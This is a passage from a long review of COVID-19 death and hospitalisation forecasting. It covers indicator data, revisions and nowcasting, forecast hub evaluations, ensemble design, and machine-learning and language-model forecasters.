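$$Q_\tau(y_{t+h}) = \alpha + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\beta_j\,y_{t-7j} + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\gamma_j\,x_{t-7j}$$

Here $Q_\tau$ is the quantile at level $\tau$. The researchers used quantile autoregression, fitting a separate equation for each of seven quantiles at each horizon. This method assumes no particular shape for the forecast distribution, and it minimises the same error that the WIS measures. All regions shared the same coefficients, which the researchers refitted every day on the last 21 days of data (6,426 observations).

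| Indicator | Delay | Revisions | Gain over past cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor visits with confirmed COVID-19 (Change Healthcare insurance claims) | 3–5 days | Large | Among the largest at short horizons |
| Doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms (Change Healthcare claims) | 3–5 days | Large | Almost none |
| Doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms (other claims) | 3–5 days | Smaller | Among the largest at short horizons |
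| People who know someone ill nearby (Facebook survey) | 2 days | Rare | Moderate, and the largest at long horizons |
| Google searches for loss of smell or taste | At least a week | None | Moderate |

The best models improved modestly on a no-change baseline, with about 20% less error at short horizons and about 10% less at three weeks. The basic model achieved much of this improvement. McDonald, Bien and colleagues report in *Supplementary Information for Can Auxiliary Indicators Improve COVID-19 Forecasting and Hotspot Prediction?* that the indicators usually reduced a region's error by 2.5% to 10%. For whole states, where case counts are less noisy, only the Google searches clearly helped at every horizon.

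The gains seem to come from real information. When the researchers replaced each indicator with values drawn at random from other places and dates, the gains disappeared.

The indicators improved the forecasts mostly when cases were flat or falling. When cases rose by at least 25% in a week, only the model with Google searches beat the basic model on average. All the models tended to forecast too few cases when cases were rising and too many when they were falling, and the indicators corrected the overestimates better than the underestimates. This may be because the indicators led cases more clearly in flat and falling periods, as McDonald and colleagues found.

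Google searches were the only indicator that helped during rises, but they were also the only one the researchers did not test under real conditions, which makes the result less convincing. Google began publishing the data only in September 2020, with a delay of at least a week. The researchers used the final values with no delay, reasoning that Google could have published them faster.

These findings count somewhat against the argument that extra series matter most when an epidemic changes direction, but they do not refute it for deaths. The five indicators lead reported cases only slightly, while cases lead deaths by weeks and so have more chance to show a rise early enough to help the forecast.

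McDonald and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the final data. The models appeared up to 10% more accurate, a difference as large as the gain from an indicator in most regions. The effect was strongest at short horizons, where forecasts depend most on the latest counts. Seven days ahead, every model's error was at least 8% larger with the data available when the forecasts were made than with the final data. Even the basic model appeared more accurate than it was, because the authorities had revised the case counts too.

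Using final data also changed which models looked best. The two indicators of COVID-like symptoms measure the same thing in different insurance records and, as expected, performed almost identically on final data. On the vintages, one was among the best indicators and the other was almost useless because its early figures were revised so much. A forecaster choosing between them on final data could easily have picked the wrong one. The California and Massachusetts study of admissions used final data throughout, so its rankings might also have been different in real time.

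### What nowcasting can repair

Nowcasting means estimating the final value of recent counts before all the reports are in. If $n_{t,d}$ is the number of deaths that occurred on day $t$ and entered the count $d$ days later, the final total for day $t$, seen from today $T$, is

$$N_t = \sum_{d=0}^{T-t} n_{t,d} + \sum_{d>T-t} n_{t,d}$$

The first sum is known, and the nowcast estimates the second from past delays. The simplest version divides the count so far by the share that has usually arrived by that stage. In the example above, 8,750 / 0.7 gives the correct 12,500 cases, which removes the false fall.

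Real reporting delays vary, so the statistical models are more complex. Bergström and colleagues estimated the expected number of deaths and the reporting delays together, and let the delays change every two weeks. They also set the probability of a report to zero on days when Sweden published nothing. *Nowcasting COVID-19 Statistics Reported with Delay* counts delays in working days and lets them differ between hospitals and elderly care.

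Other series can help with nowcasts as well as forecasts. Bergström and colleagues tested this on Swedish deaths from October 2020 to May 2021. Adding the change in intensive care admissions two weeks earlier reduced nowcast error for the latest seven days by 3.9%, measured by a score similar to the WIS. Adding reported cases did not help. The gain was small, and on the logarithmic score the model without intensive care data was very slightly better. In early January 2021 the intensive care data made the model underestimate deaths, because intensive care admissions were falling faster than deaths.

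Nowcasting helps most with the first few days of data. Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, predicted final values from the revision history of each series. In Massachusetts, the case figures available after one day typically differed from the final ones by a factor of about 13, and their method cut the error to about 13%. After a week, more than 90% of cases had been reported, so there was little left to correct. Insurance claims data took far longer to finalize, and in most states the figures for 1 August 2021 were still changing six months later.

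The method did worse during the Omicron wave, when the number of infections strained reporting systems and delays no longer followed their past pattern. If only 60% of last week's 12,500 cases had been reported but the forecaster still divided the count by 0.7, the nowcast would be 10,700, and growth would appear to be 7% instead of 25%. A nowcast is therefore least reliable in a sudden surge. It also cannot recover infections that nobody tested for, or account in advance for a change of definition.

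Tang and colleagues tested how accurately they could estimate the final counts, but did not test forecasts made from those estimates. More accurate recent counts should improve forecasts of deaths, though their results do not show by how much.

### What became of the data feeds

Several of the series behind the pandemic forecasts are no longer updated. Johns Hopkins University, whose global counts of cases and deaths many forecasters used, stopped collecting data on 10 March 2023. Government Technology reported that US states and counties had been sharing less data since 2021. WOGX's *Johns Hopkins shuts down COVID-19 data tracking hub after 3 years* reported that by the end only New York, Arkansas and Puerto Rico still published daily counts. The old data remain available, and Our World in Data (2023) switched its charts to weekly figures from the World Health Organization.

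The CDC's national totals of cases and deaths ended with the US public health emergency two months later, on 11 May 2023. *COVID-19 Surveillance After Expiration of the Public Health Emergency Declaration* (Silk, Scobie and colleagues, 2023) describes what replaced them.

| US series | During the emergency | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | National totals, daily and then weekly from October 2022 | No national total, though individual case records continued |
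| Hospital admissions | Daily | Weekly, with a gap in the requirement in 2024 |
| Deaths | National totals by date of report | Provisional counts from death certificates, by date of death |

The gap in hospital reporting began on 1 May 2024, when the pandemic requirement ended and reporting became voluntary, according to *Hospitals push back on new rules to report capacity, COVID data* (Becker's Hospital Review). A fall in reported national admissions over the next six months could therefore mean fewer patients or fewer hospitals reporting. From 1 November 2024, CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, again required hospitals to report patients with COVID-19, influenza and RSV, this time weekly.

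That system was still in place at the end of 2025, when CDC's *Agency Forms Undergoing Paperwork Reduction Act Review* (2025) proposed small changes to the hospital forms. The US forecast hub is still forecasting admissions in 2026. Nursing homes must still report COVID-19, influenza and RSV every week, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Removes COVID-19 HCP Vaccination Measure from SNF QRP*.

A US forecaster can still relate admissions to deaths, but has no national case total to use as another predictor. Models fitted during the pandemic also need refitting, because the lag between admissions and deaths is about two weeks shorter in the death-certificate counts than it was in the old national totals.

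## How accurate were death forecasts made during the pandemic?

The best forecasts of COVID-19 deaths had about 40% less error than a no-change forecast, averaged over one to four weeks ahead. Many other models did no better than the no-change forecast, and even the best were usually too low while a wave was rising and too high while it was falling. Most of the evidence comes from the forecast hubs, which are a harder test than many of the studies described so far because teams had to submit their forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, using only the data available that week.

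### The US hub

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* scored forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. It covered 55 locations: the 50 states, the District of Columbia, three territories and the country as a whole. Twenty-eight models had enough complete forecasts to qualify, including the hub's ensemble and no-change baseline. The table shows some results for the 50 states.

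| Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 47% | 86% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 22% | 52% |
| No-change baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 9% | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 46% | 87% |

Of the 26 models from outside teams, 17 had less error than the baseline and nine had as much or more. Most models' prediction intervals were too narrow. Only three of the 28 models had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes, and for three others they contained barely a third. A model with intervals that were much too narrow could still score fairly well if its medians were close to the outcomes, as USC-SI_kJalpha did. The last model in the table had reasonable coverage but three times the baseline's error, probably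 because some of its forecasts were very far off.

The ensemble was the only model to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time and the only one to outperform the baseline in every location. However, it was seldom the best model for a particular state and week, and it ranked first less often than any other model.

Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. The baseline's error grew faster, with its average WIS rising from 35.8 deaths per state to 70.1, so 19 models beat it at four weeks, compared with 11 at one week. A model can therefore improve relative to the baseline at a longer horizon even though its forecasts are less accurate. Two teams also forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state. Their error was about three to four times as large as at one week, mostly because they had not allowed for large enough increases in deaths.

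Twenty-four of the 28 models used case counts and ten used hospital data, but extra data did not guarantee accuracy. Of the seven outside models with a relative WIS of 0.75 or less, four used data other than cases, admissions and deaths, such as people's movements.

The evaluation cannot show how much case counts contributed to forecast accuracy, because there was no proper comparison group. Four models did not use case counts directly: the baseline, a random walk much like it, the ensemble (most of whose members did use them), and a model with a relative WIS of 1.51 that differed from the others in many other ways. The evaluators point out that the hub did not collect pairs of forecasts made with and without a given input.

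### Why deaths were easier to forecast than cases

In *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) evaluated a similar hub covering 32 countries from March 2021 to March 2022. The hub collected forecasts of both cases and deaths, so they could compare the two. The table shows the ensemble's median relative WIS across countries, with the no-change baseline at 1.

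| | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Deaths | 0.69 | 0.76 |

One week ahead, the ensemble improved on the baseline slightly more for cases than for deaths. Four weeks ahead, its advantage had almost disappeared for cases but not for deaths. Its 95% intervals for deaths had about the right coverage at every horizon, while those for cases were increasingly too narrow at longer horizons. These scores leave out some difficult weeks, because Sherratt and colleagues removed forecasts made around any count that later changed by more than 5%.

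The lag between cases and deaths is one reason for the difference. A four-week forecast of deaths can draw partly on cases already counted. People who catch COVID-19 typically infect others within a week, so forecasting cases four weeks ahead requires predicting several rounds of infection and the share of infections that tests will find.

The spread of delays, which flattens waves of deaths, also smooths out random variation. Suppose weekly infections, and cases with them, vary at random by about 10% around a steady level. If the variations are independent, then with the delays in the worked example expected deaths vary by only

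$$10\% \times \sqrt{0.2^2+0.4^2+0.3^2+0.1^2} \approx 5.5\%$$

This helps less where few people die. When 100 deaths are expected in a week, chance alone gives the count a standard deviation of about 10%, compared with 1% for 10,000 cases. Small death counts may explain why the US ensemble improved on the baseline by only about 10% in Vermont, Guam and the US Virgin Islands, but by about 60% in New York.

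Health authorities also counted deaths more consistently than cases, with fewer errors and fewer later corrections. Sherratt and colleagues add that vaccination changed the trend in deaths gradually, which suited models that extended recent trends. Omicron changed the severity rate abruptly, but it circulated widely only in the last few months of their study, so a yearly average could hide poor death forecasts from those months. The US evaluation ended before Omicron appeared.

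Case forecasts did especially badly when cases were rising, which was when they were most needed. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the forecasts' 95% intervals.

### The German and Polish studies

Evaluators who choose their methods after seeing the results may favour some models, even unintentionally. To avoid this, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues published the scoring rules for *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2021) on 8 October 2020, four days before the first forecasts. They collected forecasts from 13 teams over ten weeks that autumn. Their second study, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022),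 covered forecasts from 15 models over 12 weeks from January to March 2021.

The table divides the median ensemble's WIS by that of the no-change baseline, using the scores in the two studies.

| | Cases, 1 week | Cases, 2 weeks | Deaths, 1 week | Deaths, 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, autumn 2020 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Poland, autumn 2020 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Germany, early 2021 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
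| Poland, early 2021 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The ensemble's advantage in forecasting cases shrank from one to two weeks ahead in every row of the table, while its advantage in forecasting deaths stayed about the same or grew. Over both periods together, its death forecasts were still well calibrated at four weeks. Its case forecasts were no better than the baseline at three and four weeks, and at four weeks their 95% intervals contained only 13 of 19 outcomes in Germany and 10 of 19 in Poland.

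These ratios partly depend on how well the baseline suited the period. German cases levelled off in November 2020, which favoured the no-change baseline, while many models forecast a continued rise. German deaths rose fairly steadily that autumn, so the baseline was easy to beat. The studies also tested a simple method that extended the latest week's growth or decline if the last three counts had all moved in the same direction. For German deaths one week ahead, it scored 134 in autumn 2020, about the same as the ensemble's 135. In early 2021, the ensemble did better, scoring 150 against the simple method's 269. The early 2021 result is better evidence that the models could predict departures from the recent trend, though it rests on only 12 forecasts.

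The autumn study also shows how case counts can mislead. In November 2020, several models predicted that German deaths would level off, probably because cases had done so a few weeks earlier. Deaths kept rising, and most forecasts for the week ending 19 December were much too low. Cases had continued to increase among the oldest people, who were the most likely to die, but most of the models did not separate cases by age.

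### Forecasts as waves rose and fell

The US evaluators separately examined waves in which deaths changed quickly, including the autumn 2020 wave in the upper Midwest and the spring 2021 wave in Michigan. Models generally predicted too few deaths as deaths rose and too many as they fell, especially four weeks ahead. In the waves examined in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but the intervals were very wide and the medians had the same errors.

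The ensemble's worst four-week forecasts were for the week ending 5 December 2020, as the winter wave was growing. Its average weighted interval score (WIS) was 111.7 deaths per state, and 15 of the 26 other models did better. The ensemble takes the median of many forecasts, so it does badly when most teams expect too little change.

Cases usually start rising or falling before deaths do, so forecasters could sometimes predict a change in the direction of deaths. On 22 February 2021, the Polish ensemble correctly predicted that deaths would soon start rising, although its median did not show how long the rise would last. The German ensemble did worse that January, when the models predicted a fall in deaths too early. Bracher and colleagues report that it then switched to predicting a further rise after an unexpectedly bad week.

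Most case forecasts missed the rise that the Alpha variant caused in Germany in late February 2021. The totals in their data were still falling, because cases of the older variant were declining faster than Alpha cases were growing. In the forecasts made on 15 February, only one model predicted an upturn. It extended recent trends in each county and added them up, so it may have picked up early growth in a few states. But it had also wrongly predicted upturns earlier in the decline. Another model's forecasts went from the lowest of all to the highest after its team added Alpha to it on 1 March.

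Local knowledge sometimes improved forecasts. Two Polish teams using detailed simulations of individual people predicted the peak in cases in early April 2021, while most other models forecast a continued rise. The teams later said they had anticipated the tighter restrictions of 27 March and thought the season might also slow the virus.

### Why scoring only the turning points is unfair

Hospitals most need good forecasts when an epidemic changes direction, but scoring models only on those weeks rewards forecasters who always predict a change. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

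Suppose weekly deaths are 100 in nine weeks out of ten and 200 in the other. One forecaster always predicts 200, and another always predicts 100. In the week of the surge, the first has an error of zero and the second an error of 100. Over all ten weeks, the second has an average error of 10 and the first an average error of 90, and a hospital that relied on the first would have prepared for a surge in nine weeks that had none.

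A fairer method is to choose the weeks using information available to forecasters at the time, such as a sharp rise in cases over the previous two weeks. Some of those rises will lead to a wave of deaths and others will not, so always predicting a wave would not give a model an advantage. The US analysis of individual waves is good evidence that forecasts were poor during those waves, but it would be a bad way to choose between models because the waves were selected after the fact.

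### The English consensus projections

England's government advisers also combined several models. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* (Manley, Bayley and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the advisers' projections of admissions, occupied beds and deaths from November 2021 to December 2022, which usually reached four to six weeks ahead. The teams had to assume that nothing would change except the population's immunity, so the projections were not strictly forecasts. This distinction mattered little for most of the period, because England ended its last legal restrictions in February 2022.

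The combined projection was more reliable than any single model, but it did worst around peaks and troughs. All the models tended to overpredict admissions, especially near the peaks. For deaths, the combined projection's 90% intervals were too wide, containing more than 90% of outcomes, but their coverage was still better than any single model's.

The way the models were combined may help explain the wide intervals. The English team averaged the probabilities the models gave each outcome, while the hubs averaged the models' quantiles or took their median. Suppose one model forecasts 200 deaths and another 300, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 20. Averaging their quantiles gives a 90% interval of 217 to 283, as narrow as either model's own. Averaging their probabilities gives 174 to 326, because the combined distribution includes both models' predictions. Averaging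 probabilities therefore allows for disagreement between models, but it can make intervals too wide when the individual models already allow for enough uncertainty.

### How many models does an ensemble need?

The European hub first used the mean of the models' quantiles, then switched to the median in July 2021 because a few outlying forecasts had made the ensemble's intervals extremely wide. Sherratt and colleagues later applied both methods to the whole year of forecasts. The table shows each method's scores for deaths relative to the baseline, averaged over all countries and weeks.

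| Weeks ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the models | 1.81 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 0.84 |
| Median of the models | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

If four models forecast 100 deaths and a fifth forecasts 10,000, the mean is 2,080 and the median is 100. The median ensemble beat the baseline at every horizon. The mean ensemble, built from the same forecasts, did worse than a forecast of no change at horizons of up to three weeks.

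Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, used European hub data from five countries to test how many models an ensemble needs. They compared ensembles built from many combinations of the available models with an ensemble of all of them. Ensembles of three or four models achieved most of the improvement. Adding more models brought smaller gains but made the results less dependent on which models were included.

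They also tried using only the three, five, eight or ten models that had done best over the previous four weeks. This did not consistently improve the ensemble, and for deaths it more often made it slightly worse. One likely reason is that a model's recent success is a weak guide to how it will do next. Evidence from the US gives more support for using past performance, at least for deaths. The US hub began to weight models by their past scores in November 2021, but by 2026 it was using a plain median.

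Becker and colleagues recommend the plain median of about four to six models. Mixing model types made no clear difference in their data, but they classified models by method rather than by input data, so their results do not show whether an ensemble of death forecasts benefits from combining models that use case counts with models that do not. They also warn that selecting models might be more useful in other pools, because theirs contained no nearly identical or consistently poor models.

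An ensemble cannot correct an error that all its members share, such as predicting too few deaths because testing has fallen. The CDC gives a similar warning about its current ensemble.

### Did forecasting fail?

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2022) argue in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that epidemic forecasting had a dubious record before the pandemic and that COVID-19 made its failures more prominent. They blame poor data, wrong assumptions, lack of transparency, groupthink, selective reporting and estimates that changed greatly with small changes in the inputs.

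The argument began well before the publication date. *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (International Institute of Forecasters, 2020) links to a first version from 11 June 2020, published alongside an opposing piece by Taleb. The US hub had produced its first ensemble forecast of weekly deaths only days earlier, so the original criticism concerned forecasts from the first few months of the pandemic and could not reflect later evaluations.

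Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that both the forecasters and their critics were wrong. A variable is fat-tailed if rare, extreme values strongly affect its average. A pandemic's final death toll is fat-tailed because infections multiply and most outbreaks stay small while a few kill millions. A single number is a poor forecast for such a variable, and its failure does not show that the danger was small. *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), a blog post about both papers, notes that both express distrust of experts endorsed by the media.

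Taleb and his co-authors rightly object to single-number forecasts of a pandemic's total toll. Their objection applies less to forecasts of deaths over the next few weeks, because many of the people who will die are already infected and the hubs collected full sets of quantiles. The US ensemble's 95% intervals missed 10% of outcomes instead of the expected 5%, a real but modest flaw. Ioannidis and his co-authors were right that many individual models were unreliable, but their paper's title goes too far for short-term forecasts of deaths, where an ensemble consistently beat a simple baseline.

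Some later evaluations were less favorable. In *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) compared 22 models' four-week forecasts of state deaths in 2021 and found that 17 of the models did worse than the no-change baseline. They used many of the same forecasts as the US hub evaluation but measured accuracy differently, by dividing each week's deaths by the forecast and taking the geometric mean of these ratios.

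This measure can make the no-change baseline look much better than it is. Suppose deaths double from 100 to 200 and then fall back to 100. The baseline is wrong by a factor of two both times, but the ratios are 2 and 0.5, so their geometric mean is 1, a perfect score. The measure shows whether forecasts are consistently too high or too low, but not errors that cancel out over a wave. Colonna and colleagues also reported the spread of the ratios, on which the baseline did relatively badly.

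The study's results on uncertainty are more convincing. Only six of the 22 models had forecast distributions that passed its test of statistical accuracy in a typical state, and models that were close on average did not always have realistic intervals. The CDC's ensemble did well in this study too, although it failed the test in 12 of 49 states.

*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two-thirds of the models failed to beat a no-change forecast of cases and a third failed to beat a straight-line trend. It questions whether health agencies should publish such forecasts on official websites. The hub evaluations support this concern for case forecasts more than a week or two ahead. Death forecasts did better, so health agencies have more reason to publish an ensemble forecast of deaths, provided they also show the prediction intervals.

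### When a forecast changes what happens

Some forecasts may have been wrong because people acted on them. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, replying to a critic of early projections, argues that a dire prediction can lead people to change their behaviour and so reduce infections. It also points out that many of the largest early death projections were explicit worst cases, which assumed that nobody would do anything to stop the virus. Comparing such a projection with actual deaths tests that assumption more than it tests the model.

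This effect is smaller for short-term forecasts of deaths. In the worked example, suppose people test positive a week after infection and everyone reduces contact as soon as a forecast appears. Deaths one and two weeks ahead would not change, because everyone who will die by then is already infected. About 20% of deaths three weeks ahead and 60% of deaths four weeks ahead would come from infections that occur after the forecast. A strong reaction could therefore make a good four-week forecast look too high, but it could not explain the error in a bad one-week forecast.

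The US hub asked teams to allow for every possible change in policy and behaviour, while the English teams had to assume no such changes. A US forecast that missed because of a new restriction therefore counted as an error, even if the forecast had helped to bring about the restriction. The evaluators mention this feedback but could not measure it. In practice, most US models also relied on assumptions about the future, and only seven of the 28 explicitly assumed that behaviour would change.

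### What the hubs forecast in 2026

The US hub no longer collects forecasts of deaths. Its forecasts of hospital admissions now cover the current week and the next three. In June 2025 the CDC began accepting forecasts of the share of emergency visits due to COVID-19, and in February 2026 it added them to its public ensemble page.

The European project that collected death forecasts from 2021 and 2022 is now an archive, and the German and Polish hub largely merged into it in 2021. Researchers can still use these archives to test new ways of combining forecasts, as the 2026 ensemble study did, but they can't use them to determine whether the methods that worked in 2021 would work with today's lower death counts and reduced testing.

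## Do machine-learning models get more out of the same series?

A machine-learning model can learn relations between cases, admissions and deaths that a VAR cannot, but there is little evidence that this has improved forecasts of deaths. Most work from 2025 and 2026 forecasts hospital admissions or flu instead. Google's forecasting system, which ranked first on the US leaderboards in the 2025–26 season, used no related series in its first published test.

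### What a nonlinear model can learn

In a VAR of the raw counts, 1,000 extra admissions always add the same number of deaths. In a nonlinear model, their effect can depend on the state of the epidemic. Suppose 10% of patients die in normal weeks and 15% die in weeks with more than 2,500 admissions, when hospitals are overcrowded. Then 1,000 admissions lead to 100 deaths and 3,000 lead to 450. A straight line through those two points predicts 275 deaths from 2,000 admissions instead of 200, and −5 deaths from 400 admissions instead of 40. A model that can switch between the two death rates predicts all four figures correctly.

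The lag can vary in the same way. If patients die sooner when intensive care is full, as seems to have happened in Osaka, a nonlinear model can give recent cases more weight in those weeks.

As the earlier worked example showed, deaths four weeks ahead also depend on how fast cases are growing. If cases keep changing by the same factor $g = c_t/c_{t-1}$ each week, deaths in that example are

$$d_{t+4} = 0.01\,c_t\,(0.2g^3 + 0.4g^2 + 0.3g + 0.1)$$

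A VAR of the raw counts cannot represent this formula, because it never multiplies or divides one count by another. A VAR in logs approximates it fairly well, so a forecaster can get some of the benefit of machine learning by taking logs.

Flexible models need many more examples than a VAR does. A model can learn that the death rate jumps when admissions exceed 2,500 only if its training data include enough weeks above that level, and a single state may have had only a handful. Researchers therefore pool data from many places. Fifty states over two years give 5,200 weekly rows, but far fewer separate waves, because most states had their waves at about the same time. Pooling also assumes that the same relation holds everywhere, unless the inputs describe how the places differ.

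Machine-learning models also forecast well only if the next wave resembles past ones. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and each tree predicts an average of past outcomes, so a forest trained on weeks with at most 500 deaths cannot forecast 600. Forecasting the growth rate instead of the count helps with this, but it doesn't help when the disease itself changes. For example, no model could have learned Omicron's lower death rate from data that ended before Omicron.

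### From three series to one forecast

Gradient boosting, a common method, adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. To forecast deaths two weeks ahead, the forecaster makes a table with one row for each state and week. The columns contain cases, admissions and deaths per million people in that week and each of the three weeks before, which makes 12 inputs. A final column contains deaths two weeks later, which the model must predict.

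The model starts from the average of that final column, say 12 deaths per million. The first tree splits the rows by admissions, adding 10 if there were more than 150 per million in the latest week and subtracting 4 otherwise. The second tree fits the remaining errors. When admissions were above 150, it might add 5 if cases had doubled in two weeks and subtract 1 if they had not. It would change nothing for the other rows. A state with 200 admissions per million and doubling cases gets a forecast of 12 + 10 + 5 = 27 deaths per million. Rising cases add to the forecast only when admissions are already high, which a linear equation cannot express.

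Real models use hundreds of trees, each with a small effect. The forecaster decides when to stop adding trees by checking the forecasts against later weeks not used for training.

To get prediction intervals, the forecaster can fit a separate model for each quantile, as McDonald and colleagues did with their regressions. For the quantile at level $q$, the model minimises the pinball loss:

$$L_q(y,\hat y) = \begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } y \ge \hat y \\ (1-q)(\hat y - y) & \text{if } y < \hat y \end{cases}$$

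For the 0.9 quantile, the loss is 0.9 for each death above the forecast and 0.1 for each death below it. The average loss is lowest when about 10% of outcomes are above the forecast.

A recurrent neural network processes the weeks in order and updates a list of numbers that summarises the series so far, so it does not need a fixed set of lags. Training determines how long each count influences the forecast.

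### Models built during the pandemic

In *Ensemble Machine Learning Methods for Modeling COVID19 Deaths*, Bathwal, Tirumala and colleagues (2020) forecast daily deaths in US counties from past cases, deaths and people's movements, but not hospital admissions. For 14-day forecasts, several of their models used data from 15 to 18 days before each target day, so they didn't need to forecast cases first. But even their forecasts for the next day ignored the latest two weeks of data.

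In spring 2020, one team had too few 14-day periods to train its recurrent network well, so the team first trained it on 3-day and 7-day forecasts. Another small network combined the forecasts of all the team's models. The combined forecast won a competition at Caltech with more than 50 teams.

A later deep-learning model forecast cases and deaths in each US state one to four weeks ahead (Du, Dong and colleagues, 2022, *A Deep Learning Approach to Forecast Short-Term COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*). Its inputs included mobility, survey and climate data as well as epidemic data. Over a year, it beat the hub ensemble in many places and periods, especially three and four weeks ahead, but its accuracy varied greatly.

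The model Ma and colleagues built with Google searches was mostly a linear regression with a penalty that removes weak predictors. They took case and death counts from the New York Times because the newspaper did not revise past figures, which kept later corrections out of the inputs.

### Language models that forecast hospitalisation trends

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, usually to predict the next word. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*, adapted Meta's LLaMA 2 to epidemic forecasting and called the result PandemicLLM. For each US state and week, it predicts whether COVID-19 hospitalisations, rather than deaths, will fall substantially, fall moderately, stay stable, rise moderately or rise substantially.

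The data include reported cases, hospitalisations, vaccination rates, public health policies, the spread of variants, and facts about each state's population and health system. The researchers turned them into a prompt of about 300 words for each state and week. Language models handle long series of numbers poorly, so a small recurrent network first converts the hospitalisation series into a form the language model can use. This step raised accuracy by 17% to 24%.

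The test of the model covered all 50 states over 16 weeks, starting in September 2022. The table shows how often each method chose the correct trend out of five.

| Method | One week ahead | Three weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| PandemicLLM (largest version) | 57.1% | 48.6% |
| Recurrent network | 46.8% | 37.8% |
| ARIMA | 41.6% | 36.7% |
| Latest mix of trends across states | 47.1% | 34.3% |

PandemicLLM was clearly the most accurate, but the models it was compared with lacked its information on policies and variants. Its advantage could therefore come from the extra information, the language model or both. One test isolated the effect of the variant information. In October 2022, an official report described BQ.1, a new Omicron subvariant. Including variant information in the prompts reduced the error of the medium-sized version's three-week forecasts by 28% on average. This supports using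 variant reports, but it does not show how much case counts contributed.

The published version, *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), extended the test to 19 months. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *EpiEvolve*, trained PandemicLLM on data up to May 2021 and tested it over 81 weeks. They compared it with the hub ensemble and their own system, EpiEvolve, which adds a memory of past forecasts.

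| Main variant | Hub ensemble | PandemicLLM | EpiEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Alpha to Delta | 39.3% | 58.7% | 62.4% |
| Omicron BA.1 | 45.8% | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| Omicron BA.2 | 46.9% | 64.2% | 68.7% |
| Omicron BA.5 | 13.9% | 43.1% | 56.3% |
| Omicron BQ.1 | 16.5% | 45.6% | 58.2% |
| Whole period | 32.5% | 56.1% | 62.9% |

PandemicLLM's accuracy dropped by a third when BA.5 took over, as one would expect of a model trained on earlier waves. Retraining it as new data arrived raised its overall accuracy only to 56.6%. EpiEvolve leaves the trained model unchanged. Once a week's outcomes are known, it writes a short note on each forecast and what should have changed it. It adds notes from similar situations to later prompts, giving less weight to those from before the latest shift. It also turns recurring errors into written rules. After a change of variant, EpiEvolve took two weeks to return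 to its usual accuracy, while PandemicLLM took five.

The hub ensemble's scores are suspiciously low. A random choice among the five trends would be right 20% of the time, more often than the ensemble was during the BA.5 and BQ.1 periods. The ensemble forecasts counts rather than trends, so converting its forecasts into five categories may have put it at a disadvantage. The comparison with PandemicLLM is better evidence for EpiEvolve.

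### Forecasting programs written by AI

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system that uses a language model to write forecasting software. The language model receives a description of the task, the data and the scoring rule, and writes a program. ERA runs the program and scores its forecasts. It then picks one of the programs written so far, usually a high-scoring one, and prompts the language model to improve it. ERA can return to an older program when the latest changes stop helping. For the COVID-19 test, each search produced about 2,000 programs.

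ERA forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season, for the current week and the next three. For each forecasting period, it used the program that had done best over the previous six weeks. The only inputs were past admissions and population sizes, with no case or death data. ERA's average weighted interval score was 26, against 29 for the hub ensemble (lower is better).

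ERA also wrote its own versions of eight models from the hub, using short descriptions of them. Six scored better than the originals. The two that scored worse lacked other data that the originals had used, which is weak evidence that related data helped.

But the comparison was unfair to the hub, because ERA used the admissions figures as they stood on 1 May 2025, while the hub teams had only the figures available each week. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) grouped the forecasts by how much the latest count was later revised. Relative WIS here compares ERA with the hub ensemble rather than a no-change baseline.

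| Later revision of the latest count | Relative WIS |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

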